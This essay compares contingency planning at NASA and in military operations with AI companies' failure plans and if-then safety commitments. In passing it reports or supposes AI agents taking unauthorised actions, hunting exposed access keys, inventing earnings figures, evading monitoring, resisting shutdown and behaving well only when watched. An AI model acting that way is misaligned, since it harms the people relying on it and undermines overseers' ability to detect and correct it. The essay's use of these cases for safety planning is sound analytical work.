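On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but they couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. One came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage. None of the requests produced a picture. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for the flight, asked who needed the images and found no formal requirement for them, and NASA withdrew the request that had already reached the military. The engineers needed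 pictures to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted a proven need before they would ask for pictures. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on at least six earlier flights, all of which returned safely, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Ham also told a meeting during the flight that there wasn't much they could do about the damage. This may be the strongest argument in the record for writing a failure plan. People without a plan may believe they can't fix a fault, see little point in looking for it, and so fail to notice that they need a plan.

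At the board's request, NASA later worked out what it could have done. Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February, with carbon dioxide again setting the limit. Another shuttle, Atlantis, was already being prepared for a 1 March launch. Staff working around the clock could have had it ready by about 10 February without skipping safety checks, and Columbia's crew could have crossed over in spacesuits. NASA judged this difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week. A repair looked much less promising. Astronauts would have stuffed the hole with scraps of metal and bags of water that would then freeze, and nobody knew whether the patch would survive re-entry.

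This study began with the knowledge that the wing had a fatal hole. Managers in January 2003 would have had to risk a second crew, in a shuttle with the same kind of foam, on much weaker evidence. But getting the pictures would have taken little effort.

When shuttles flew again in 2005, crews inspected the heat shield in orbit with cameras and sensors on a long boom. If they found serious damage, they could wait on the International Space Station while NASA prepared another shuttle to fetch them. A 2009 mission to repair the Hubble telescope couldn't reach the station, so NASA kept a second shuttle, Endeavour, on a neighbouring launch pad. No rescue mission was ever needed, so we can't know whether one would have worked. The inspections mattered as much as the spare shuttle, because managers could now routinely find out whether the heat shield was damaged, which Rocha's team had been unable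 to do.

### Plans for the aftermath

NASA also requires its centres and programmes to write mishap preparedness and contingency plans, under its procedural requirements on mishaps (NPR 8621.1). Flight rules help a crew get through a failure, whereas these plans deal with the aftermath of an accident or a near miss. They cover whom to notify, how to make the site safe, and how to preserve hardware, records and witnesses' accounts. An interim response team collects the evidence until the official investigators take over.

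AI companies would need much the same things after an incident. A system may automatically delete its logs within days, and an engineer may accidentally destroy evidence by restarting a server. It also helps to choose the investigators before anyone knows whom they might blame.

Columbia shows the value and the limits of arranging an investigation in advance. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA drew up a plan for an outside investigation board, so its administrator could activate the board on the day Columbia broke up. But members of Congress complained that the board was too close to NASA, and the agency had to revise the board's charter. An AI company that appoints its own investigators in advance should expect the same complaint.

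### How far the record can be trusted

People remember Apollo 11 and Apollo 13 because they are good stories, but they rarely hear about the hundreds of flight rules that were never needed, or about a rule that made a minor fault worse. A fairer sample would include the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. Kranz recalls that everyone knew pure oxygen was dangerous and that the test had been going badly, yet none of the controllers used their authority to call it off. An engineer at an AI company might similarly hesitate to suspend a model whose earlier misbehavior did no harm.

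The stories may also have become more dramatic with retelling. Garman remembered the simulated alarm as happening "a few months" before Apollo 11, while Hersch dates it to eleven days before launch. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main point, and the landing transcript confirms how fast Houston answered. But the claim that the simulation made the difference rests mainly on what the participants said decades later.

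A larger problem is that the record has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how plans help than of how much they help. Researchers testing crisis checklists in operating rooms could run the same emergencies with and without a list, but nobody can repeat the Moon landing without Garman's sheet. NASA also had talented controllers, expensive simulators and engineers who would work all night, so it might have coped with many failures without written rules.

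Spacecraft are also much easier to understand than AI models. Adler's colleagues had written every instruction in a computer with fewer than 40,000 words of memory, so they could say exactly what a 1202 alarm meant and test what would happen next. Nobody can yet work out a frontier model's behaviour this precisely from its internal numbers. A model may also behave well only in a simulation, whereas a faulty oxygen tank behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching.

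AI companies have one large advantage over NASA's flight directors, which is that they can usually suspend an agent for an hour with modest disruption and restart it if nothing is wrong. Armstrong couldn't pause in mid-descent while Houston looked into the alarm, and a needless abort would have meant giving up the landing. A company can therefore write rules that stop a model on much weaker evidence than a flight director would have needed to call off a landing.

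## The record of contingency planning in defence

Unlike NASA's flight directors, military planners face an opponent who is trying to make their plan fail. A misaligned AI model could also work against the people running it, so in this respect military planning may be the closer comparison for AI companies.

### Branches, sequels and war games

A branch is an option that planners prepare for a foreseeable change during an operation, such as the loss of a supply base. A sequel is a plan for what follows the operation or one of its phases, whether the outcome is success, stalemate or defeat. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) summarises branches as "what if?" and sequels as "what's next?" An AI company that plans only how to suspend a model has a branch but no sequel, and will still have to decide whether to restart, retrain or retire the model.

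Staff link each branch to a decision point, an event at which the commander will have to choose, and work out the earliest and latest time for that choice. In NATO's worked example, the commander must decide whether to move to another supply base. One condition for moving is that the threat of a ground attack has disrupted the main base for more than two weeks. The others concern the commander's own side. The second base must be ready, the host country must be able to guard it, and the commander must have the authority to move. Conditions about one's own side, such as whether the engineer on duty is allowed to switch to an older model, are easy to leave out of a failure plan.

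Before the commander chooses a plan, the staff test the candidates in a war game, playing through the operation against an enemy who responds. Ideally they test each plan against both the enemy's most likely actions and its most dangerous ones. They then compare the plans and recommend one, which the commander can accept, change, merge with another or set aside and ask for something new. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists branches and sequels among the results of the war game, so the staff learn from the game which contingency plans they need.

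In a war game, the person playing the enemy can work out how to get around the team's precautions, which a premortem doesn't require anyone to do. An AI company could ask one engineer to play a model that is trying to avoid being shut down, while others try to catch it using the company's existing monitoring.

NATO warns that a war game neither validates nor invalidates a plan, and that staff should use the results as pointers to risks and opportunities. Its doctrine describes good practice but gives no figures on whether war-gamed plans do better. The closest experiment in defence tested premortems rather than war games, and in it officer cadets made fewer errors on a field course.

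### Eisenhower's note

On 5 June 1944, the day before the Normandy landings, the Allied supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, wrote a few sentences to use if the landings failed. His *"In Case of Failure" Message* announces the withdrawal of the troops, praises their courage and ends, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone."

Eisenhower's corrections make it plain that the decisions were his. He had first written that "the troops have been withdrawn", and changed this to "I have withdrawn the troops". He began the next sentence with "This particular operation", then crossed that out and wrote about "my decision to attack" instead.

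The note assigned responsibility for failure before anyone knew whether the landing would fail. Like the statement Safire drafted in case the astronauts were stranded, it did nothing to rescue anyone. It was written as if the troops had already been withdrawn, whereas an operational plan for a failed landing would have had to specify when to give up a beach, which ships would collect the men and who would cover them.

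A leader's promise to take the blame could also help prevent failure, because subordinates might report trouble sooner. But Eisenhower kept the note in his wallet and showed it to his naval aide, Harry Butcher, only on 11 July, so it can't have had this effect on D-Day. A chief executive who wanted this benefit would have to promise staff before the launch that they would take the blame.

### The rescue mission of 1980

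In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The American rescue plan covered two nights. Helicopters would fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to a desert site, Desert One, refuel from transport planes, and carry the rescue force on to a hideout. Six senior officers who had no part in the operation, led by Admiral James Holloway, later reviewed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the public version of the officers' findings.

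By mid-January, three months before the attempt, the planners had fixed how many helicopters they needed at each stage.

| Stage | Helicopters required | Helicopters available in April |
|---|---|---|
| Aboard the carrier | 8 | 8 |
| At launch | 7 | 8 |
| Ready to fly on from Desert One | 6 | 5 |
| At the hideout | 5 | None, because the mission had ended |

On the night of 24 April, one crew abandoned their helicopter in the desert after a warning about a rotor blade. A second helicopter turned back when its instruments failed in a dust cloud, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump that nobody could repair in time. With five working helicopters left, the mission's commander, Major General James Vaught, told Washington that he intended to abort, and President Carter agreed.

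The rule didn't end all argument. Time's *Debacle in The Desert* reports that the leaders at the site debated whether five helicopters would be enough, and the officer in charge concluded that they might have to leave hostages or soldiers behind in Tehran if anything else went wrong. The Pentagon believed that four helicopters could lift everyone out, Time reports, but planners feared losing two or more during the rescue. The minimum of six therefore had a reason, which people had worked out before the team was in the desert at night with five months of preparation behind it. Anyone who wanted to go on had to argue against that minimum, whereas during Columbia's last flight the engineers who wanted to look for damage had to make the case.

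We can't know whether aborting was right. An article from IDGA, a defence conference organiser, suggests that it may have been a mistake, because nobody had explored beforehand whether the mission could continue with five helicopters. That is a fair criticism, since the plan set a threshold for aborting but no alternative for falling just short of it. However, the helicopters had also arrived between 50 and 85 minutes late, and Holloway's group thought that this delay could well have led to something worse even with six in working order.

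The reserve was a weaker part of the plan than the rule. If each of $n$ helicopters independently has probability $p$ of being fit to fly on, the chance of having at least six is

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each helicopter in the 1980 Iran hostage rescue mission had a 90% chance of remaining usable, independently of the others, eight helicopters would give a 96% chance of having the six required. If each had a 75% chance, eight would give 68% and ten would give 92%. These probabilities are only illustrations, and a dust cloud affects every helicopter at once, so the failures would not be independent. Eighteen months of fleet records suggested that eight were enough, but Holloway's group thought that planners free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten. The main constraint was secrecy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on a White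 House meeting eight days before the mission, Carter and his national security adviser agreed to raise the number from seven to eight, but went no higher for fear of losing surprise.

### What the crews didn't know

The plan's weather annex covered the risk of dust, with a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in each area and month. But the planners kept the forecasters and pilots apart for secrecy, and an intelligence officer carried weather information between them. The pilots said afterwards that nobody had told them about the dust. A premortem list would be no more useful if it stayed with the people who wrote it.

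The blade warning was also foreseeable, since it had come up in training. It meant that a blade might have a crack, and standard procedure was to abandon the flight. Yet this type of helicopter had flown 38,216 hours without a crack in the part concerned, and the manufacturer had calculated that even a cracked blade would last about 15 hours at 130 knots. Holloway's group said the crew could have made a better-informed decision, though it didn't say they should have flown on. The crew followed a trigger written for ordinary flying, where abandoning a flight does little harm.

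The pilot who turned back in the dust was about 25 minutes from clear air. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather at Desert One was good. The crew of a transport plane knew this, but strict limits on radio use kept them from telling him. He also didn't know how many helicopters were left, and his would have been the sixth.

The minimum of six applied to the whole force, but each crew decided alone whether to turn back, and nobody in the air could keep count. An AI company could repeat this mistake if its plan requires at least three of five safeguards to be working and three teams each switch one off for a sensible reason. Unless somebody tracks the total, the company will discover the problem only when it needs the safeguards.

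### The withdrawal

Eight men died and five more were injured after the decision to stop. One helicopter was moving aside so that another could refuel for the flight home when it struck a transport plane full of fuel and soldiers.

Nobody had rehearsed Desert One in full. Ten days before the mission, crews had practised refuelling with two transport planes and four helicopters. On the night, there were more aircraft, and the noise, dust and darkness made it hard to talk or to recognise anyone. The commander at the site had no identifiable command post, and some helicopter pilots didn't know who he was or what authority the people giving them orders had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report concludes that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed these problems, but doesn't claim that it would have prevented the collision.

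The abort plan assumed that the crews would fly their helicopters back to the carrier. After the collision, the commander put everyone on the remaining transport planes and left five helicopters behind, three of them with classified material aboard. The plan for destroying helicopters required men to place grenades in them by hand, which he judged too dangerous so close to people and other aircraft. For the earlier raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, planners had fitted explosives in advance to the helicopter they meant to abandon.

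Other preparations worked. The planners had expected traffic on the road beside the site, and when a bus came, a team assigned to watch the road stopped it and detained the 44 people on board. The planners had thus prepared well for passing vehicles and for deciding when to abort, but poorly for the withdrawal. A company that drills switching off an AI agent should also drill the next hour, when customers' systems may have half-finished changes and no agent to complete them.

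An outside critic might have spotted the gap. Early on, the planners considered having a few experienced people review the plan as it developed, but decided against it to preserve secrecy, so they criticised their own work. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody ever published a final written plan. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, heard oral briefings without the staff who would normally help them find flaws in a plan. The group recommended a standing panel of reviewers with security clearance, and thought such reviewers should have carried out regular "worst-case" analyses. AI companies also like to keep unreleased models secret, and could likewise use a few trusted reviewers from outside the project.

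The Joint Chiefs had an existing contingency plan for countering terrorism. The planners used parts of it, but they built a new task force from nothing instead of adopting the plan's organisation. They had no realistic chance of a successful rescue until the end of March, almost five months after the embassy was seized. Holloway's group believed that the planners could have started faster with the existing plan.

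The people who made these criticisms acknowledged that they knew the mission had failed and that they began by listing everything that troubled them. They all agreed that no single action had caused the failure and that all their suggestions together couldn't have guaranteed success.

### A war game with the wrong winner

A war game can reveal a plan's weaknesses only if the organisers let the plan fail. Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest joint experiment the US military had ever run, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It combined real and simulated troops to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force.

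OODA Loop reports that early in the game, Van Riper struck first at a fleet of 16 US ships and sank much of it in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and started again. They then restricted what his side could do, for example by ordering it to switch on its air-defence radars so that US forces could destroy them, and the US side won.

Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". In the *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he complained of limits on his side's freedom that could affect how the military judged its new ideas. He had an interest in saying so, and described his assessments as subjective. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out that the command in charge admitted much the same in its own review.

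Restarting was reasonable in itself, because thousands of troops were in place and sending them home after the opening attack would have wasted most of the exercise. CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, distinguishes war games meant to educate players or give them experience from analytic ones meant to produce findings. A restart does no harm in a training game, but when the aim is to find out whether an idea works, the first result is a finding, and a later victory under altered rules can't invalidate it.

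AI companies face the same temptation when they test their safeguards. Suppose testers get past a model's monitoring on the first morning by a route the organisers consider unfair, and the organisers ban that route so that the rest of the week isn't wasted. That may be reasonable, but the person who approves the launch should still see that first result.

### The timetables of 1914

Plans can also leave the people who made them with too few choices. Before the First World War, the general staffs of the great powers planned to call up millions of reservists and move them to the frontiers by rail, on schedules that took years to prepare. Each feared that a rival who mobilised first would gain a decisive lead. On 1 August 1914, when it briefly seemed that France might stay out of the war, the Kaiser wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke,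 replied that nobody could improvise such a move.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor based his explanation of the First World War on this rigidity. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he described the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In modern doctrinal terms, the generals had one very detailed plan and hardly any branches.

Many historians disagree. The National Interest's *The Great War* observes that historians, including German ones, now give more weight to Germany's responsibility than to the idea that the war was a terrible accident. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay is the subject of an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017), thinks this approach underrates how far the Germans were reacting to Russian moves. But he also holds that the Russians and the French knew the risks they were running, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that statesmen were trapped by their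 railways. Historians even dispute what the German plan was. In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, Zuber defends his claim that the Schlieffen Plan, named after Moltke's predecessor, was never the actual war plan. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) calls each successive consensus on the war's origins "fragile and short-lived".

It would therefore be rash to cite 1914 as proof that detailed plans cause disasters. The case does illustrate that rigidity is most dangerous when a plan commits people to something they can't undo. The rule about six helicopters was also rigid, but it required people to stop, which was meant to leave them free to try again. An AI company should therefore be wary of a rule that automatically deletes a model or sends customers an accusation, because a false alarm would do lasting damage.

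### Plans that exist only on paper

The sociologist Lee Clarke raises a more basic objection in *Mission Improbable*, that some plans could never work and serve another purpose. He calls these plans "fantasy documents", and his examples include plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and clean up enormous oil spills. The companies that shipped oil through Prince William Sound in Alaska had clean-up plans before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, but Clarke found those plans unrealistic.

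Lee Clarke thinks organisations write "fantasy documents", plans based on little or no experience, to show that they are in control, and that these plans may reassure the organisations as well as the public. If he is right, a fantasy document can be worse than no plan, because it helps an organisation win permission for an activity that people would otherwise reject. Clarke and Perrow make this argument about Shoreham, an abandoned nuclear power station in New York State. They describe how organisations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems, and suggest that this is one reason these organisations fail to learn.

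Frontier AI companies fit this description well. They have little experience of serious misalignment incidents, they want permission to keep building more capable models, and publishing a plan is far easier for them than accepting a delay. A plan for recovering a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers could well be a fantasy document, because nobody has shown that such a recovery is possible.

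But Clarke's argument applies to plans that lack the practice, equipment and staff to carry them out, and outsiders can check for that. An inspector can count the boats and floating barriers in an oil-spill plan, and time how long they take to reach a given spot. At an AI company, the inspector could ask the engineer on duty, without warning at three in the morning, to cut off a test agent, and see whether the password works. A plan is more credible when people have practised it, the equipment and staff it requires are available, and someone independent of the organisation has checked both.

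These checks have limits. The 1980 rescue had trained crews and real aircraft, but only partial rehearsals and no outside review, and it went wrong in the parts that had not been rehearsed. Millennium Challenge shows that an organisation can stage a huge exercise and still keep it from disproving the organisation's ideas, so inspectors should have some say in the scenario. Nobody can hold a realistic drill for rebuilding a country after nuclear war. Where a drill is impossible, Clarke's suspicion is hard to rebut, and the honest course is to treat the danger as having no plan.

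Reports written after a disaster may deserve the same suspicion. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" reports are written to prove that somebody in authority has done something. The test of whether anyone learned from a disaster is whether changes followed. The failed rescue passes fairly well, since it contributed to the creation of a permanent US Special Operations Command in 1987.

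### The missing cases

Eisenhower told Butcher that he had written a similar note before every amphibious operation of the war and had torn up the others. The Normandy note survives because Butcher asked to put it in his diary. For each plan that historians can study, people may have thrown away many others once they no longer needed them, and those would mostly be plans for operations that succeeded.

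Failures leave better records than successes because they lead to inquiries. Holloway's group interviewed everyone it wanted to and examined 23 issues. If the sixth helicopter had been fit to fly and the rescue had succeeded, probably nobody would have asked whether the pilots knew about the dust. The best evidence for rules like the minimum of six helicopters would be missions that a commander called off because of such a rule and from which everyone returned safely, but those missions are the least likely to be investigated.

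Secrecy also keeps some cases out of the public record. The public version of the Holloway report omits classified material. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, reports that the Pentagon released only part of Van Riper's critique, after a request that took eleven years and a review by five agencies. Plans for real operations against current opponents are likely to stay secret for longer than this critique of an exercise, so outsiders cannot work out how often contingency plans succeed.

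## How if-then safety commitments compare with failure plans

AI companies keep most of their emergency planning private, but they publish promises about models they haven't built yet. Many of these are if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will apply safeguards or delay until they are ready. A failure plan also pairs a trigger with an action, so the two are easy to confuse. But a company that has only the commitment may have no written plan for what to do when an agent misbehaves.

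### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop if-then commitments and argue for them publicly, and explained them in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model failed a set of safety evaluations would pause related work and other developers would too, whereas a company can adopt Karnofsky's version on its own.

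The company first chooses a "tripwire" capability. In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire is the ability to coach an amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no real expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The company promises to release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't meet both conditions, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep a copy.

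People can accept this promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Those who think it is coming soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect the promise to require little more than some tests. The promise also gives security and safety teams a target to work towards before the capability appears.

The difficulty is knowing when a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the real experiment, so companies mostly test models on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score proves little, so these tests become less useful as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". In August, OpenAI announced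 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra.

Neither statement means a model had crossed the threshold. A commitment therefore has to specify what the company will do when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest the model is getting close to the threshold.

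Karnofsky also warns that if-then commitments don't suit every risk. They work best for a small number of separate catastrophes that a company can prevent. When harm builds up over many smaller incidents, noticing and reacting may work better. The misalignment incidents that companies have disclosed so far mostly look like this second kind of risk. An agent doesn't need a new dangerous capability to hunt for exposed access keys or invent earnings figures, so no capability threshold would have detected this behavior.

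### What the companies promise now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

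The misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports. It also expects to meet the stricter standard it recommends to all developers, but doesn't guarantee this. So for the threshold closest to a misalignment incident, Anthropic firmly promises only to publish an assessment.

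Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay its model until it has done so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

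The automated-research threshold shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, then decided in July that it wouldn't count if progress stayed level only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

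OpenAI (2026) describes its April 2025 Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, although the company published a further document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a model with "high" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "critical" capability, which could open unprecedented new routes, must also have them during development.

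The framework also leaves room for exceptions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so in the critic's view the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can meet a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards by deciding that the ones it has are sufficient.

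Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, left even more open. It listed "critical capability levels" and a range of safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards each level needed. Karnofsky notes that Google intended to match safeguards to levels in a later version. If a model reached a warning level too early, Google would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could keep its promise without pausing anything.

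### Before and after the safeguards fail

| | Premortem | Failure plan | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people assume | The plan has already failed | Safeguards may fail during use | A future model may have a dangerous capability |
| What triggers action | Nothing automatic; the team chooses what to change | An event, such as an agent using a stolen password | A test result or forecast about what a model can do |
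| Who acts | The team responsible for the plan | The engineer on duty, then whoever may approve a restart | Senior leaders, usually on advice from safety staff |
| Is it public? | Rarely | Usually not, apart from any statement the company issues | Usually |
| Who can change it | The team | The managers responsible for the response | The company's leaders or board, unless a law fixes it |

Most if-then commitments take effect before anyone uses the dangerous capability, while a failure plan starts once a safeguard has failed or appears to have failed. Suppose tests show that a new model could break into other companies' networks. A commitment might require the developer to keep the model in-house until its containment is stronger. If the model gets out anyway and enters another company's network, the developer needs a failure plan that lists whom to call there.

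Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that companies have concentrated on preventing failures and neglected preparing to respond to them. Their policies cover evaluations, conditions for deployment and limits on use, and assume that prevention will mostly work. Even prevention that is 99% reliable will sometimes fail, and in a crisis the companies, cloud providers and public agencies involved may be discussing for the first time what each of them will do. Mengesha lists several emergencies for which the policies have no explicit trigger or response, including a cyberattack that disrupts a biology laboratory's safety systems and serious psychological harm to vulnerable people from long use of a model.

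Part of the criticism is out of date. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation, response and external reporting. The section describes what OpenAI itself will do, whereas Mengesha is mainly concerned with whether organisations know one another's plans. The paper also relies on Anthropic's 2023 policy, which no longer applies.

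### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios for possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios that concern them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted.

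Comparing plans could reveal faults that no organisation would find alone. An AI company might plan for its cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent, while the provider plans to wait for the company's instructions. In the Iran rescue mission, each helicopter crew made a defensible choice without knowing what the others had done.

Companies have several reasons to resist. Preparedness benefits everyone, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, so each would rather others did it. Vague intentions are also useful in negotiations with regulators and competitors, and a precise trigger limits what managers can do later. Mengesha cites experiments with a climate game in which players cooperate to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even though they understand what is at stake and would prefer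 to cooperate.

The registry would also cost money to run, because someone has to write scenarios, find measurable warning signs and keep monitoring them. Without that work, it will decay into an occasional check-in. Badly chosen triggers will either raise too many false alarms, which creates pressure to relax the standards, or miss real problems, which lets damage accumulate unnoticed.

Mengesha suggests encouraging companies to file by rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. However, the bond would give them a reason to write triggers that would hardly ever be met, or to avoid looking for the warning signs. Reviewers would have to reject such plans, and would need enough technical knowledge to recognise them.

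The paper acknowledges that organisations might file detailed responses that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. These would be fantasy documents in Clarke's sense, but with official standing. Mengesha's minimum version includes regular tabletop exercises, which might expose some of these plans. A registry would probably add most for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the damage crosses from one organisation to another, and least when an agent misbehaves inside one company and can be stopped there.

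### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise.

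Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found that a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability was "overly rigid", and now prefers to ask what a convincing argument for safety would have to show.

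*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the change qualified support. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also supports the new public goals and risk reports, although they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

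Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and that this promise was supposed to hold under competition. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, so it is fair to ask why that exception wasn't enough.

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments wouldn't, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He proposed regulation and, until it was in place, an escape clause for cases where a less careful developer was about to take the lead.

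Anthropic has since paused twice without the old promise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

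These pauses show that a company can stop without having committed to it in advance, but not that it will stop when it has more to lose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the November delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the company judges whether it has met its own standard. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That might mean investors are less hostile to pauses than people assume, but rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend, and one morning's trading isn't enough to separate the two effects.

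Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei now wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". A law that bound every developer would remove much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to bind itself, at least in the countries that passed it.

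### For and against binding oneself

People write a rule in advance because they expect their judgment to be worse later, and a chief executive with a finished model and impatient customers will be under heavy pressure to make an exception. A written threshold also means that those who want to continue have to justify continuing, as with the minimum of six helicopters at Desert One.

However, people know less when they write a rule than when they apply it. Under Anthropic's early policy, a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" for further tests instead, saying it had come to believe that the abilities it had described didn't require those safeguards. Anthropic may have honestly changed its mind, but a company that wanted to weaken an inconvenient rule would give the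 same reason, and an outsider can't tell from the text which happened.

Even small promises can be awkward to keep. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Outsiders could learn of the lapse only because the rule was so specific. A promise to test models "regularly" would have set no deadline to miss. Anthropic used the extra days well, and its next policy extended the interval to six months, which critics could call loosening a rule after breaking it.

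Some critics want companies to honour the commitments they would have made years ago. A cautious developer in 2020 might well have promised to pause if a model deceived people or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things in tests. These critics think companies should act as if they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed and the companies have taken them.

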